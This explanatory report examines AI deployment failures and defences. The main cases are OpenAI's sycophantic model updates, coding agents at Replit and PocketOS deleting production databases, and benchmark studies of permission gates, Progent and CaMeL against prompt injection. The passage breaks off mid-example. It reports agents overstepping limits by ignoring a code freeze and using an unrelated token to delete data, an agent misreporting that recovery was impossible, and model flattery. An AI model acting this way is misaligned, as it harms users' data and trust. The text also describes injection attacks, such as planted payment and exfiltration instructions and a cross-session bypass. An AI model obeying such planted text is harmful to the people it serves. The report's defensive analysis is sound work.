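Two of Anthropic's three separate changes lasted much longer than OpenAI's faulty model. The changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The comparison is inexact because the flattery was more obvious and affected far more people, but it suggests that being able to replace a part quickly is of little use until someone knows which part to replace. The third change, a prompt instruction to be brief, also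 shows that testing can miss the harm a prompt change does. It had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop in performance on one of them.

### The case for one shared model

A shared model also spreads improvements. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in mental distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. If ChatGPT had been 20 services on 20 different models, OpenAI would have had to make and test that improvement 20 times, and a person in distress might have written to a service that didn't have it yet. People don't always take such worries to the service designed for them, and someone may mention suicidal thoughts while asking for help with an essay.

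Factual accuracy can improve for everyone in the same way. OpenAI gave free users a new default model in August 2026. In its tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error became about 62% less common, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). A single model also lets a company concentrate its testing. The April 2025 release went wrong partly because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Once it had written one, it could run the test on every later update to the shared model.

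But a fix can also bring new faults to the users it is meant to help. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free and cheaper Go plans, to make it less flattering and its answers shorter. Infobae reported that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. The new version's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder version. On a test of mental health conversations, it fell from 51.73 to 48.68. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI had measured the side effects and published them, but free users still received the additional errors along with the better tone.

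Replacing a shared model also takes the old one away from people who preferred it. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and more than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Some of them regarded it as a companion. Keeping old versions available would respect their wishes, but OpenAI would have more models to maintain, and a known fault could survive in more of them.

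OpenAI currently compromises by using a few shared models for different groups of users and products. The October 2026 update did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers, who get the new Luna only after using up their regular message allowance. They therefore avoided most of the additional errors, but also missed the less flattering answers.

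## Coding agents that deleted production databases

The flattering version of GPT-4o did harm through text, which permissions could not have blocked. Coding agents write and run software, so they can also do harm through the systems they have access to. Software companies usually have a production system, which customers use, and a development or staging system, where programmers test changes. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, an agent working in a test system deleted a company's production database. Both mistakes would have done little damage if the agent had only had access to the test system.

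### Replit's shared database

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from descriptions in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of SaaStr, a business software community, spent nine days in July 2025 using the agent to build an app for that community. By 18 July the agent had deleted the app's database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

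Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and he wrote eleven of his warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in his messages to the agent, and Replit had no setting to enforce it.

Replit gave each app one database for both testing and live records, so the access the agent needed to build the app also let it delete real data without having to find a password. Lemkin had not realized that testing and live records shared a database.

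Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) described the recovery as manual, whereas Lemkin credited Replit's built-in function in his post. Replit's databases ran on storage from another company, Neon, which can recreate a database as it was at an earlier time. The agent apparently had no way to delete that history, even though it could delete the records.

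Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. A user who took the agent at its word might have given up on data that was still recoverable, so checking recovery options with the vendor is safer than asking the agent that made the mistake.

Within days, Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. It also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. Replit no longer lets the agent modify the production database, and the agent reads live data through a read-only copy, so the same mistake would now destroy test data instead.

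The agent can still affect live records when a user publishes a new version of an app, because Replit then applies the agent's changes to the development database's structure to the production database. If the agent has removed a column of customer addresses in development, publishing can remove the real addresses. Replit flags such changes and waits for approval, so the protection depends on someone reading the warning. If that person approves a bad change, the production database can be restored to an earlier point, up to seven days back on the Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

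### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in its staging system. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

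The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to the job and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token allowed everything its owner could do, in every project on the account.

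Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the choice wasn't obvious when users created a token. Both had a point, because Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area) and for one environment within a project, such as staging, but none limited to one kind of operation, such as editing web addresses.

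The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway attaches a volume's backups to the volume itself and Crane could no longer see them after the deletion. The newest copy he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

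Railway also keeps offsite copies of every customer's data in case of disasters such as hardware failure. By Sunday it had recovered the PocketOS data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this took 30 minutes once they were in touch. It is unclear from their accounts whether Railway used the offsite copies or the volume's own backups, which Abdelwahab said had only looked unavailable. Either way, at least one recent copy survived the deletion. Most of the delay came before the restoration. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

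Eight months earlier, Railway (2025) had introduced a way to restore volumes that customers deleted by mistake. People using its website had 48 hours to restore a volume, but a request sent by a program still deleted it at once. Railway later extended the 48 hours to those requests (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also began delaying the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer.

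Crane published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautioned that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model asked to explain its action will produce a plausible answer, which may not describe the real cause. The agent also listed rules it had broken. The one it quoted in full banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. A request to Railway is not a git command, so an agent could have obeyed that rule as written and still deleted the volume.

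### The same deletion under four different limits

Each of the four limits below is one that PocketOS or Railway might have added before the agent made its mistake. Two could have stopped the deletion, and the other two would have made it reversible.

| Limit | Would the deletion have gone through? | Loss to PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only credential | No | None |
| Token for one resource | No with a staging token; probably yes with a production token | None, or the same as before |
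| 48-hour delay on deletion | Yes, but PocketOS could have undone it | A short interruption |
| Backups in a separate administrative domain | Yes | An interruption, plus any changes since the last backup |

Railway would have refused the request if the agent had used a read-only credential. But this protection only works if every credential the agent can find is read-only. If PocketOS had given the agent a read-only token and left the other one in its file, the agent could still have deleted the volume. PocketOS couldn't have made that other token read-only, because it was meant for changing web addresses. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* explains that outside apps connecting through a user's login can be given viewer access. This would suit an agent that diagnoses problems, but an agent that fixes them needs permission to change something.

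Limiting a token to one environment protects only the resources outside that environment. A staging token would have stopped the deletion, assuming that staging and production did not share the volume. But PocketOS probably needed to change the web addresses of its production services, and the narrowest standard token for that job covered the whole production environment, which presumably included the database volume. To be safe, the token would also have needed a limit on which operations it could perform. Some companies offer such limits. For example, Twilio's *Restricted API Keys, Conversations (classic) permissions* (2026) describes keys that can read conversations but cannot delete users.

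A delay before the deletion became permanent would not have prevented it, but Crane noticed it quickly and contacted Railway within ten minutes. If he could have undone it then, the rental companies would have had their bookings on Saturday morning. However, a delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend would discover the loss too late.

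The delay also has to cover every way of destroying the data. In May 2026, a Railway customer asked for help after accidentally replacing a volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The 48-hour grace period described in the reply covers deleted volumes but apparently not wiped ones, which stay in place but lose their contents.

Backups are in a separate administrative domain when the credentials that control the database do not also control the backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends scheduled copies in separate storage, because wiping a volume deletes its attached backups. With a daily copy, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings and could have started restoring the rest itself. The guide also advises customers to practise restoring a backup and record how long it takes, since an untested backup may not work.

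Backups in separate storage can still be lost if the same account or company controls them and the original data. If the copies were in the same Railway account, an account-wide token might have let the agent delete them too. Even backups in an account that no agent can access depend on the company that runs it. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, although the fund had copies in more than one region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that a backup with another company saved the data.

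Crane also wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete. One of his suggestions was typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that. Approval by text message would work better, as long as the agent has no access to the phone's messages.

Of the four limits, the delay requires the least effort from customers, because Railway can set it once for everybody and it works even when someone has chosen the wrong token. But it protects only against deletion. If the agent had used the same token to copy customer records to a stranger, neither a delay nor a backup would have undone the leak, and only narrower access would have helped.

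### Why agents have more access than they need

Granting broad access saves work at first. The account token would have worked for whatever PocketOS wanted to do next, whereas a narrow token causes an error whenever the job grows beyond its permissions. People may not notice the disadvantage of a broad token until a person or program misuses it. Abdelwahab acknowledged that the easiest way through Railway's process had produced a token with more access than the work required.

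Hosting companies also designed these controls for scripts rather than agents. Programmers have long used tokens in scripts that install new versions of software automatically, and those scripts need Railway to carry out requests immediately. If Railway required confirmation, a script running overnight would stall until someone approved its request. An agent can send the same requests, but nobody has decided in advance which ones it will send.

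Agents also often inherit a person's access. Railway gives a person the same project access through its website, command-line programs and agent tools. If the person has several levels of permission for a project, the highest one applies. A founder who signs an agent in may therefore give it a founder's access for a job that a junior programmer could do.

Copying a project can spread access without anyone deciding to grant it. On Replit's older system, copying an app also copied the connection details for its database, so both apps used the same records. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

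Wide access is hard to withdraw because existing programs may depend on it. In February 2025 the hosting company DigitalOcean announced a fix for a gap in its permission checks and warned customers that they might have to recreate their tokens. Six weeks later DigitalOcean (2025) decided that old tokens would keep their previous access and only new ones would be subject to the stricter rules. This avoided breaking customers' software, but the extra access remains as long as customers keep their old tokens.

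These cases explain how excess access arises but do not measure how much of it a typical company has. Researchers could measure it by comparing what each credential allows with what it is used for over several months. The PocketOS token was an extreme case, since it allowed every operation open to its owner and the company wanted it for only two. Researchers would also need to account for permissions that are necessary but rarely used, such as permission to restore backups, which may go unused for a year.

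### How often agents delete databases

Two incidents cannot show how often agents delete production data. Both became known because a founder with an audience wrote about them, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. People rarely publicize deletions they quickly reversed or weeks when their agent caused no damage. Crane listed other cases in which Cursor's agent had reportedly destroyed files or ignored instructions to stop. The list suggests that his experience was not unique, but it doesn't establish a rate because it omits how many times people used the agent.

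To estimate how often coding agents delete production data, researchers would need the number of sessions in which agents could reach production and the share of those that ended in a loss. They would also need the same figures for human programmers to tell whether agents are more dangerous. People make such mistakes too, and Railway built its first restore function for human customers who had moved too fast or selected the wrong environment.

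A company can still decide on some protections without knowing the rate. At Railway's storage price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, thirty daily copies of a 10-gigabyte database would cost about $4.50 a month. A business like PocketOS would have good reason to keep copies where its agents can't reach them, even if storage cost several times that much and it expected such a deletion only once in a century.

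## Permission limits tested on a fully compromised model

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS do not show how much harm narrower permissions would prevent across many kinds of attack. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports an experiment that measures this by assuming that the model has already failed and counting the attacks that still succeed.

The experiment tests a gate, a program between an agent and its tools that checks each request and either passes it on or refuses it. Muruaga, an independent researcher, designed the gate, wrote its rules and ran the tests alone, so someone else still needs to confirm the results.

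### How permissions narrow along a chain of agents

A user may give a task to an orchestrator, which passes parts of it to other agents, which may delegate again. In Muruaga's scheme everyone in this chain, starting with the user, has a scope S = (R, A, D, X):

- R is the set of resources they may use, such as a folder or a database
- A is the set of action types they may take, such as reading, writing or sending
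- D is the set of data classes they may handle, such as public or confidential
- X is the set of pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session.

At each delegation, the gate compares the scope of the agent handing over the task with the scope that the receiving agent's role allows. The receiving agent gets only the resources, action types and data classes that appear in both, and all the forbidden pairs that appear in either:

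**S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

Suppose an orchestrator can read and write team documents and customer records. It delegates to a research agent whose role allows reading team documents and the sales database. The research agent can then only read team documents. It cannot write to them, because its role doesn't include writing, and it cannot read the sales database, because the orchestrator can't read it either.

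Every resource also has a blast score between 0 and 1. The company sets it from the number of people or systems affected, how hard the damage would be to undo, and how sensitive the data are. Each agent has a ceiling on the total score it may use, and its actions count towards that total. The maximal blast radius of agent i is the set of resources in its scope that it can still afford:

**BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i)}**

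Muruaga's default lowers the ceiling by 30% at each delegation. The table applies this reduction to Muruaga's example scores, assuming the user's ceiling is 1, nobody has used any of it yet, and all five resources are in everyone's scope.

| Resource | Blast score | User (ceiling 1.00) | Orchestrator (0.70) | Second agent (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.14 | yes | yes | yes |
| Shared team document | 0.40 | yes | yes | yes |
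| Customer record | 0.72 | yes | no | no |
| Email to an outsider | 0.78 | yes | no | no |
| Production database | 0.88 | yes | no | no |

If the chain has already used 0.14 on a calendar entry, the second agent has 0.35 left and can no longer access the shared document. The outcome depends heavily on the company's estimates, because the customer record exceeds the orchestrator's ceiling by only 0.02.

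Muruaga proves that the maximal blast radius cannot grow along the chain. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 0.7 and has used 0.1, leaving 0.6. An agent it delegates to has a ceiling of at most 0.7 and inherits the 0.1 already used, so it also has at most 0.6 left. Anything that fits within the second agent's remaining allowance therefore fits within the first's. The second agent's scope also contains only resources that are in the first's, so every resource in its maximal blast radius is also in the first agent's. The same argument applies to each later delegation.

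The proof allows the blast radius to stay the same size, so delegation reduces it only if the company sets narrower roles or lower ceilings. The proof also assumes that the attacker has not taken over the gate, and it covers only what an agent can do directly. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent can also influence the agent that delegated to it through the results it sends back.

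### When two harmless permissions are harmful together

An office assistant may need to read confidential documents to summarise a contract, and to send email outside the company to confirm a delivery date. Neither permission leaks a document by itself, but an attacker who hijacks the assistant can combine them, making it read a confidential document and email the contents to a stranger. Ordinary access checks miss this because they evaluate each request separately, and each one is permitted.

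Muruaga's gate records the types of action already taken in the session. If X contains the pair "read" and "send outside the company", the gate blocks whichever comes second. Because these action types are so broad, the rule would also stop an assistant from emailing a supplier after reading only a lunch menu. The user can lift a pair before the session starts, for example by asking the assistant to send a document to a client, but the pair then no longer protects that session.

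A second proof shows that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that X is complete, meaning that every such outcome requires both actions from at least one pair in X. Once the first action in a pair is in the record, the gate refuses requests for the second. The proof also requires the gate to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents acting at the same moment could each get permission for one action in a pair before the other's action reached the record.

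An attacker can avoid a forbidden pair of actions by adding a step, such as copying the document into another file and then sending it through an internal channel. The gate therefore also blocks certain sequences of three or more actions. But the record resets with each session, so an agent can read a document in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants against the gate, and only this cross-session attack succeeded.

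Parisel describes a case in which an agent cannot open sensitive files but can approve someone else's request to open them. Reviewers who check each agent's permissions one by one could easily miss this combination. Parisel offers a mathematical way to search for such combinations but has not tested it in an experiment.

### The AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks

Muruaga took most of the test attacks from two public benchmarks. One of them, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates an office with email, a calendar and files, a workspace in the messaging app Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the material the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send money to the attacker.

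Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and inboxes for evidence that the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. They report the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) and utility (the share of users' tasks that the agent completes). The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

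*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. A user might ask for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an order to book an appointment. In 510 cases the attacker wants to cause direct harm through a single action, such as unlocking the user's front door. In the other 544 the attacker wants data, so the agent must take two actions, retrieving the data and then emailing them. A rule restricting pairs of actions is a natural defence against the data theft, but it would not stop the agent from unlocking the door.

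### What the permissions prevented

For the main experiment, Muruaga used 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 began the user's task. After its first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call as if the model had made it. The model had no chance to refuse, so any protection had to come from the gate.

| Attack | Examples | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
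|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Sending data or money to the attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destruction | Deleting files or emails, removing a Slack user | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | Adding a calendar event, changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without the gate because the inserted call depended on something missing, such as data the agent had not yet retrieved. All 21 attempts to remove a Slack user failed for this reason, which lowers the overall success rate of destructive attacks without the gate. In the office setting alone, the gate cut that rate from 48.8% to 5.0%. It also stopped every attempt to change the bank account password, 87.5% of which had succeeded without it.

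The zero for exfiltration is not very surprising, because Muruaga knew what kinds of theft the benchmark contained, wrote rules against them, and corrected faulty settings before the final runs. If the rules forbid reading and then sending, a working gate blocks the sending. The experiment confirms that the program behaves as proved, at least for one attack inserted at a fixed point. An attacker who really controlled a model could wait, watch which requests the gate refuses, and try others.

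### What still got through

Eighteen of the 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the user's own task required the same type of action as the attack. Twelve of these attacks created calendar events and two changed scheduled payments. An agent allowed to create a calendar event for the user can also create one for the attacker, because the gate checks the type of action and not what the event contains. The other four attacks deleted files, and they succeeded because Muruaga's list did not forbid reading followed by deleting.

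Both weaknesses were much larger on InjecAgent, where Muruaga ran no model and checked only whether the gate would block each attack. The gate blocked all 544 data thefts but let through 308 of the direct harms (60.4%). In those 308 cases, the attacker needed only one action, and the agent had permission to take it. The PocketOS deletion was also a single permitted request.

Muruaga then removed one forbidden pair from the list, and 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. A security team that overlooks one combination can therefore lose much of the protection, and nothing in the gate's daily operation would reveal the gap. Mislabeling a tool has a similar effect. On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 400 attacks succeeded because two tools that export data were labeled "write". The existing rules would have stopped these attacks if the tools had been labeled "send outside the company".

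### The legitimate work that a gate blocks

Muruaga used 949 AgentDojo pairs and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to measure how much the gate reduced the completion of legitimate tasks. Without the gate, the agent completed about 84% of them. That rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gate refused every request that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who gave that approval. Even with approval, the agent failed at roughly one in ten of the tasks it could otherwise have done.

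The gate's checks took negligible computing time, with 99% finishing in less than a quarter of a millisecond, excluding network delays. The rules were short, with three to seven forbidden pairs and two to eight longer sequences for each AgentDojo setting. But someone had to assign every tool to an action type and work out which combinations were dangerous.

### Progent's rules on the details of each request

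A gate can stop some harms that take only one action if it also checks the action's details, such as who will receive a payment. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a gate with such rules in *Progent*. A rule might let an agent send Slack messages only to Alice or read only the 20 most recent emails.

Writing such rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as the agent gathers information. That model could itself be manipulated by an injection, so a separate program uses formal logic to check whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. If they do, they need approval; otherwise they take effect at once.

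In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent can only search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the model proposes wider rules, which need approval. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the rules narrow so that it can message only her. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, that would widen the rules, so the approver can reject it.

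On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate of an agent running on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. Having a human review the expansions reduced the rate to zero. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Progent cannot block attacks that stay within the task, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, or attacks that only change what the agent writes to the user.

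Muruaga compared the two gates on AgentDojo, using an earlier version of Progent with hand-written rules. Neither gate let any attack succeed, and Progent completed slightly more of the users' tasks, by 1.6 percentage points. Muruaga's forbidden pairs therefore had no measurable advantage over checking the details of each request. They may still help where a company cannot say in advance which recipients or files are legitimate.

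Progent performed worse when Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran its automatic version on the banking tasks with a smaller open model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the agent's task completion rate without an attack also fell by 16.7 percentage points. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two requests to pay a bill, where the user did not name the recipient's account. The model that wrote the rules had no account to put in them, so the rules allowed payment to the attacker's account.

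### Why the cost varies so much between tasks

Yu and colleagues work for a company that has built its own gate and does not sell Progent or Muruaga's gate. They have not released their gate's code. The gate takes its rules from a written policy instead of the user's request. In banking, for example, money may go only to someone the user has named or has paid before. The gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user already knew.

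The table compares how much each gate reduced utility, in percentage points. The figures are not strictly comparable because Muruaga's tests included planted attacks, Yu and colleagues' tests did not, and the models differed.

| Setting | Muruaga, no approvals | Muruaga, simulated approvals | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 4.0 | none | 5.0 |
| Banking | 18.8 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Office | 14.7 | 9.6 | 22.5 |
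| Slack | 16.5 | 13.0 | 76.2 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the range in their results to differences in who chooses the target of an action. A user who books a hotel usually names it, so a rule that allows only named targets rarely blocks the booking. On Slack, a user may ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The agent has to find the link by reading messages, which is also how it would find an attacker's link. The rule cannot distinguish between the two links, and with the gate on, the agent completed only 14.3% of the Slack tasks.

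Muruaga's gate lost far less on Slack and still stopped every theft there. The stronger model may have found ways around refusals. Muruaga also wrote the rules for each setting by hand, whereas Yu and colleagues had a model derive them from a one-page policy. A messaging agent can therefore be protected without losing 76 points, though a plausible rule can cause a loss that large.

Mistakes in a gate's rules can also make it block legitimate work. In another test, Yu and colleagues had a model turn a shop's policy into rules. The policy said to identify the customer before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a ban on every tool until the customer was identified. The ban included the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have started. Without checks for such mistakes, 8 of the 14 rules for a simulated airline could not work.

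A gate can also help when nobody is attacking. At that airline, 66.3% of the agent's changes to bookings broke the written policy, and the gate reduced this to 2.6%. The agent completed 47.6% of its tasks with the gate and 39.2% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that enforcing the policy made the agent less useful.

### Models that already resist the attack

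A gate adds little security if the model already ignores the planted instructions. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), another single-author study, tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without any protection, no attack succeeded against either model in 20 attempts, so the study's gate, which allowed payments only to known recipients, had no successful attacks to prevent. When there was no attack, the gate reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models.

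The whole loss came from one payment to a new recipient, so the 20-point figure is rough. But the mistake is realistic, since people regularly pay someone for the first time. For these two models and this attack, the gate made the agent less useful without making it measurably safer.

The models did not fully resist the attacks, however. With the gate on, they made seven calls that served the attacker, including two attempted password changes, and the gate blocked them all. Claude Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks while under attack, with or without the gate, so an attacker who cannot steal money from such an agent can still stop it from working.

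Other attacks are harder to resist. Kodathala gave 15 models eight scenarios based on real incidents with agents. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused half, and two models refused only 38%. A model costing a sixteenth as much as another was not always less safe, and the most expensive model was among those that refused half. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected four models, including GPT-5, to working tools for cloud computers, databases and email. They gave each planted instruction a plausible reason that fitted the context, and 84.8% of the attacks succeeded.

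Even a low success rate can be too high if the attacker can keep trying. Muruaga cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When a gate is worth its cost

A company can compare the two sides with a simple rule. If the gate stops every attack of the kind in question, it is worth having when:

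**share of tasks with an attack × attack success rate × loss from one success > share of legitimate tasks lost × cost of one lost task**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one task in 1,000 contains an attack and each task the gate blocks costs $5 of an employee's time. With Muruaga's loss of 8.6 points, the gate costs $0.43 per task. If the model falls for 1% of attacks, the gate pays for itself when a successful attack would cost more than $43,000. If the model falls for 85%, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the threshold drops to about $500. A leaked customer database could easily cost more than $43,000, but an unwanted calendar entry would cost less than $500.

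So a company should usually gate payments, password changes, deletions and messages to outsiders, even if its current model resists most attacks. It has less reason to gate small changes that people can undo. When it's unclear whether an action should be allowed, the company can have the user confirm it instead of blocking it. In Kodathala's test, asking the user about the new recipient could have let the legitimate payment go through. But users who get dozens of such questions a day may start approving everything.

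The gate must also be the only way to reach the tools. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools for files, the web and system commands switched on, the model used those and never contacted the gate. A company that leaves such a route open gets little protection in return for the lost utility.

Before a gate starts refusing requests, its owner can use records of the agent's past work to estimate how much useful work the gate would block. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules against recorded conversations and found one that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to a payment tool in conversations that had ended well. Muruaga's gate checks whether an action fits the user's task, and it can run this check in a mode that only logs violations. A few weeks of such logs would give a company a better estimate of its own lost work than an average from four simulated settings.

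## Dividing one agent's tools among narrow specialists

Besides using a gate to check each request an agent makes, a company can split the agent into several specialists that each hold only a few tools. The specialist that reads web pages cannot send a payment, so an instruction planted in a web page should do little harm. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, first with ordinary specialists and then with specialists that each had strong protection of their own.

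### MultiAgentDojo

For the tests, they built MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools of each simulated setting among specialists. An orchestrator receives the user's request and calls the specialists as if they were tools.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 14 | Email; calendar; file storage |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | Payments; files on disk; account details |
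| Slack | 21 | 5 | Slack; web pages |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Hotels; restaurants; car rental; an assistant for flights, calendar and email |

Pairing tasks with attacker goals, as in AgentDojo, gives 949 attacks. Dividing the tools did not make ordinary work harder. Judging by their scores, the five models tested completed about 68% of the harmless tasks on average with either arrangement.

After the division, 36.1% of attacks still succeeded when every agent ran on GPT-4.1, and 24.6% when every agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not report results for the same attacks on undivided agents, so we cannot tell how many attacks the division prevented. Such comparisons are often missing. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and found that only six of 21 relevant evaluations included a comparison with a single agent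 that could show whether interaction made an attack worse.

Planted text can still travel from one specialist to another, as in the example of the hijacked message sorter. In the Slack setting, the web agent cannot message anyone, but the orchestrator may pass text from the web agent's report to the Slack agent, which can send messages.

Other experiments found the same route. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), 31% of the injections sent in messages between agents succeeded. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) had already shown that outside content could take control of a multi-agent system even if each agent resisted injection on its own.

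### How CaMeL protects one agent

To protect every specialist, Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL, a design for single agents that Google DeepMind published in 2025. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use one language model to plan and another to read.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. The planning model sees this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has the reading model summarise them, and sends the result. The planning model never sees the notes, and the reading model that summarises them has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results.

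An order hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the order. OpenSSH splits its server in two for a similar reason. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) compares such designs with the way computers mark parts of memory as data, so that an attacker cannot run the contents as code. A language model normally receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no such mark.

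CaMeL gives an agent control-flow integrity, which means that a plan based only on trusted information fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. The plan can contain branches, and outside data can determine which one the agent takes, but the data cannot add new branches.

Control-flow integrity does not protect the values used in a planned step. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker who edits the notes can redirect the summary. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the company's policies, which might forbid sending private data to outsiders.

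Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time while the program runs, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about the whole job, such as closing every incident ticket before finishing. Their extension checks the complete program before the first tool call.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, because the results would otherwise have depended on which policies they chose. Their experiments therefore test whether control-flow integrity still holds in a group of agents.

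### Boundary laundering

To look for a failure, they connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator directed a database agent, which could only run queries, and a notification agent, which could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

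The database agent ran its query and returned the records. The orchestrator's reading model summarised them. Up to this point CaMeL worked as intended. The planted text had not reached either agent's planning model, and both agents followed the same plans they would have followed without it.

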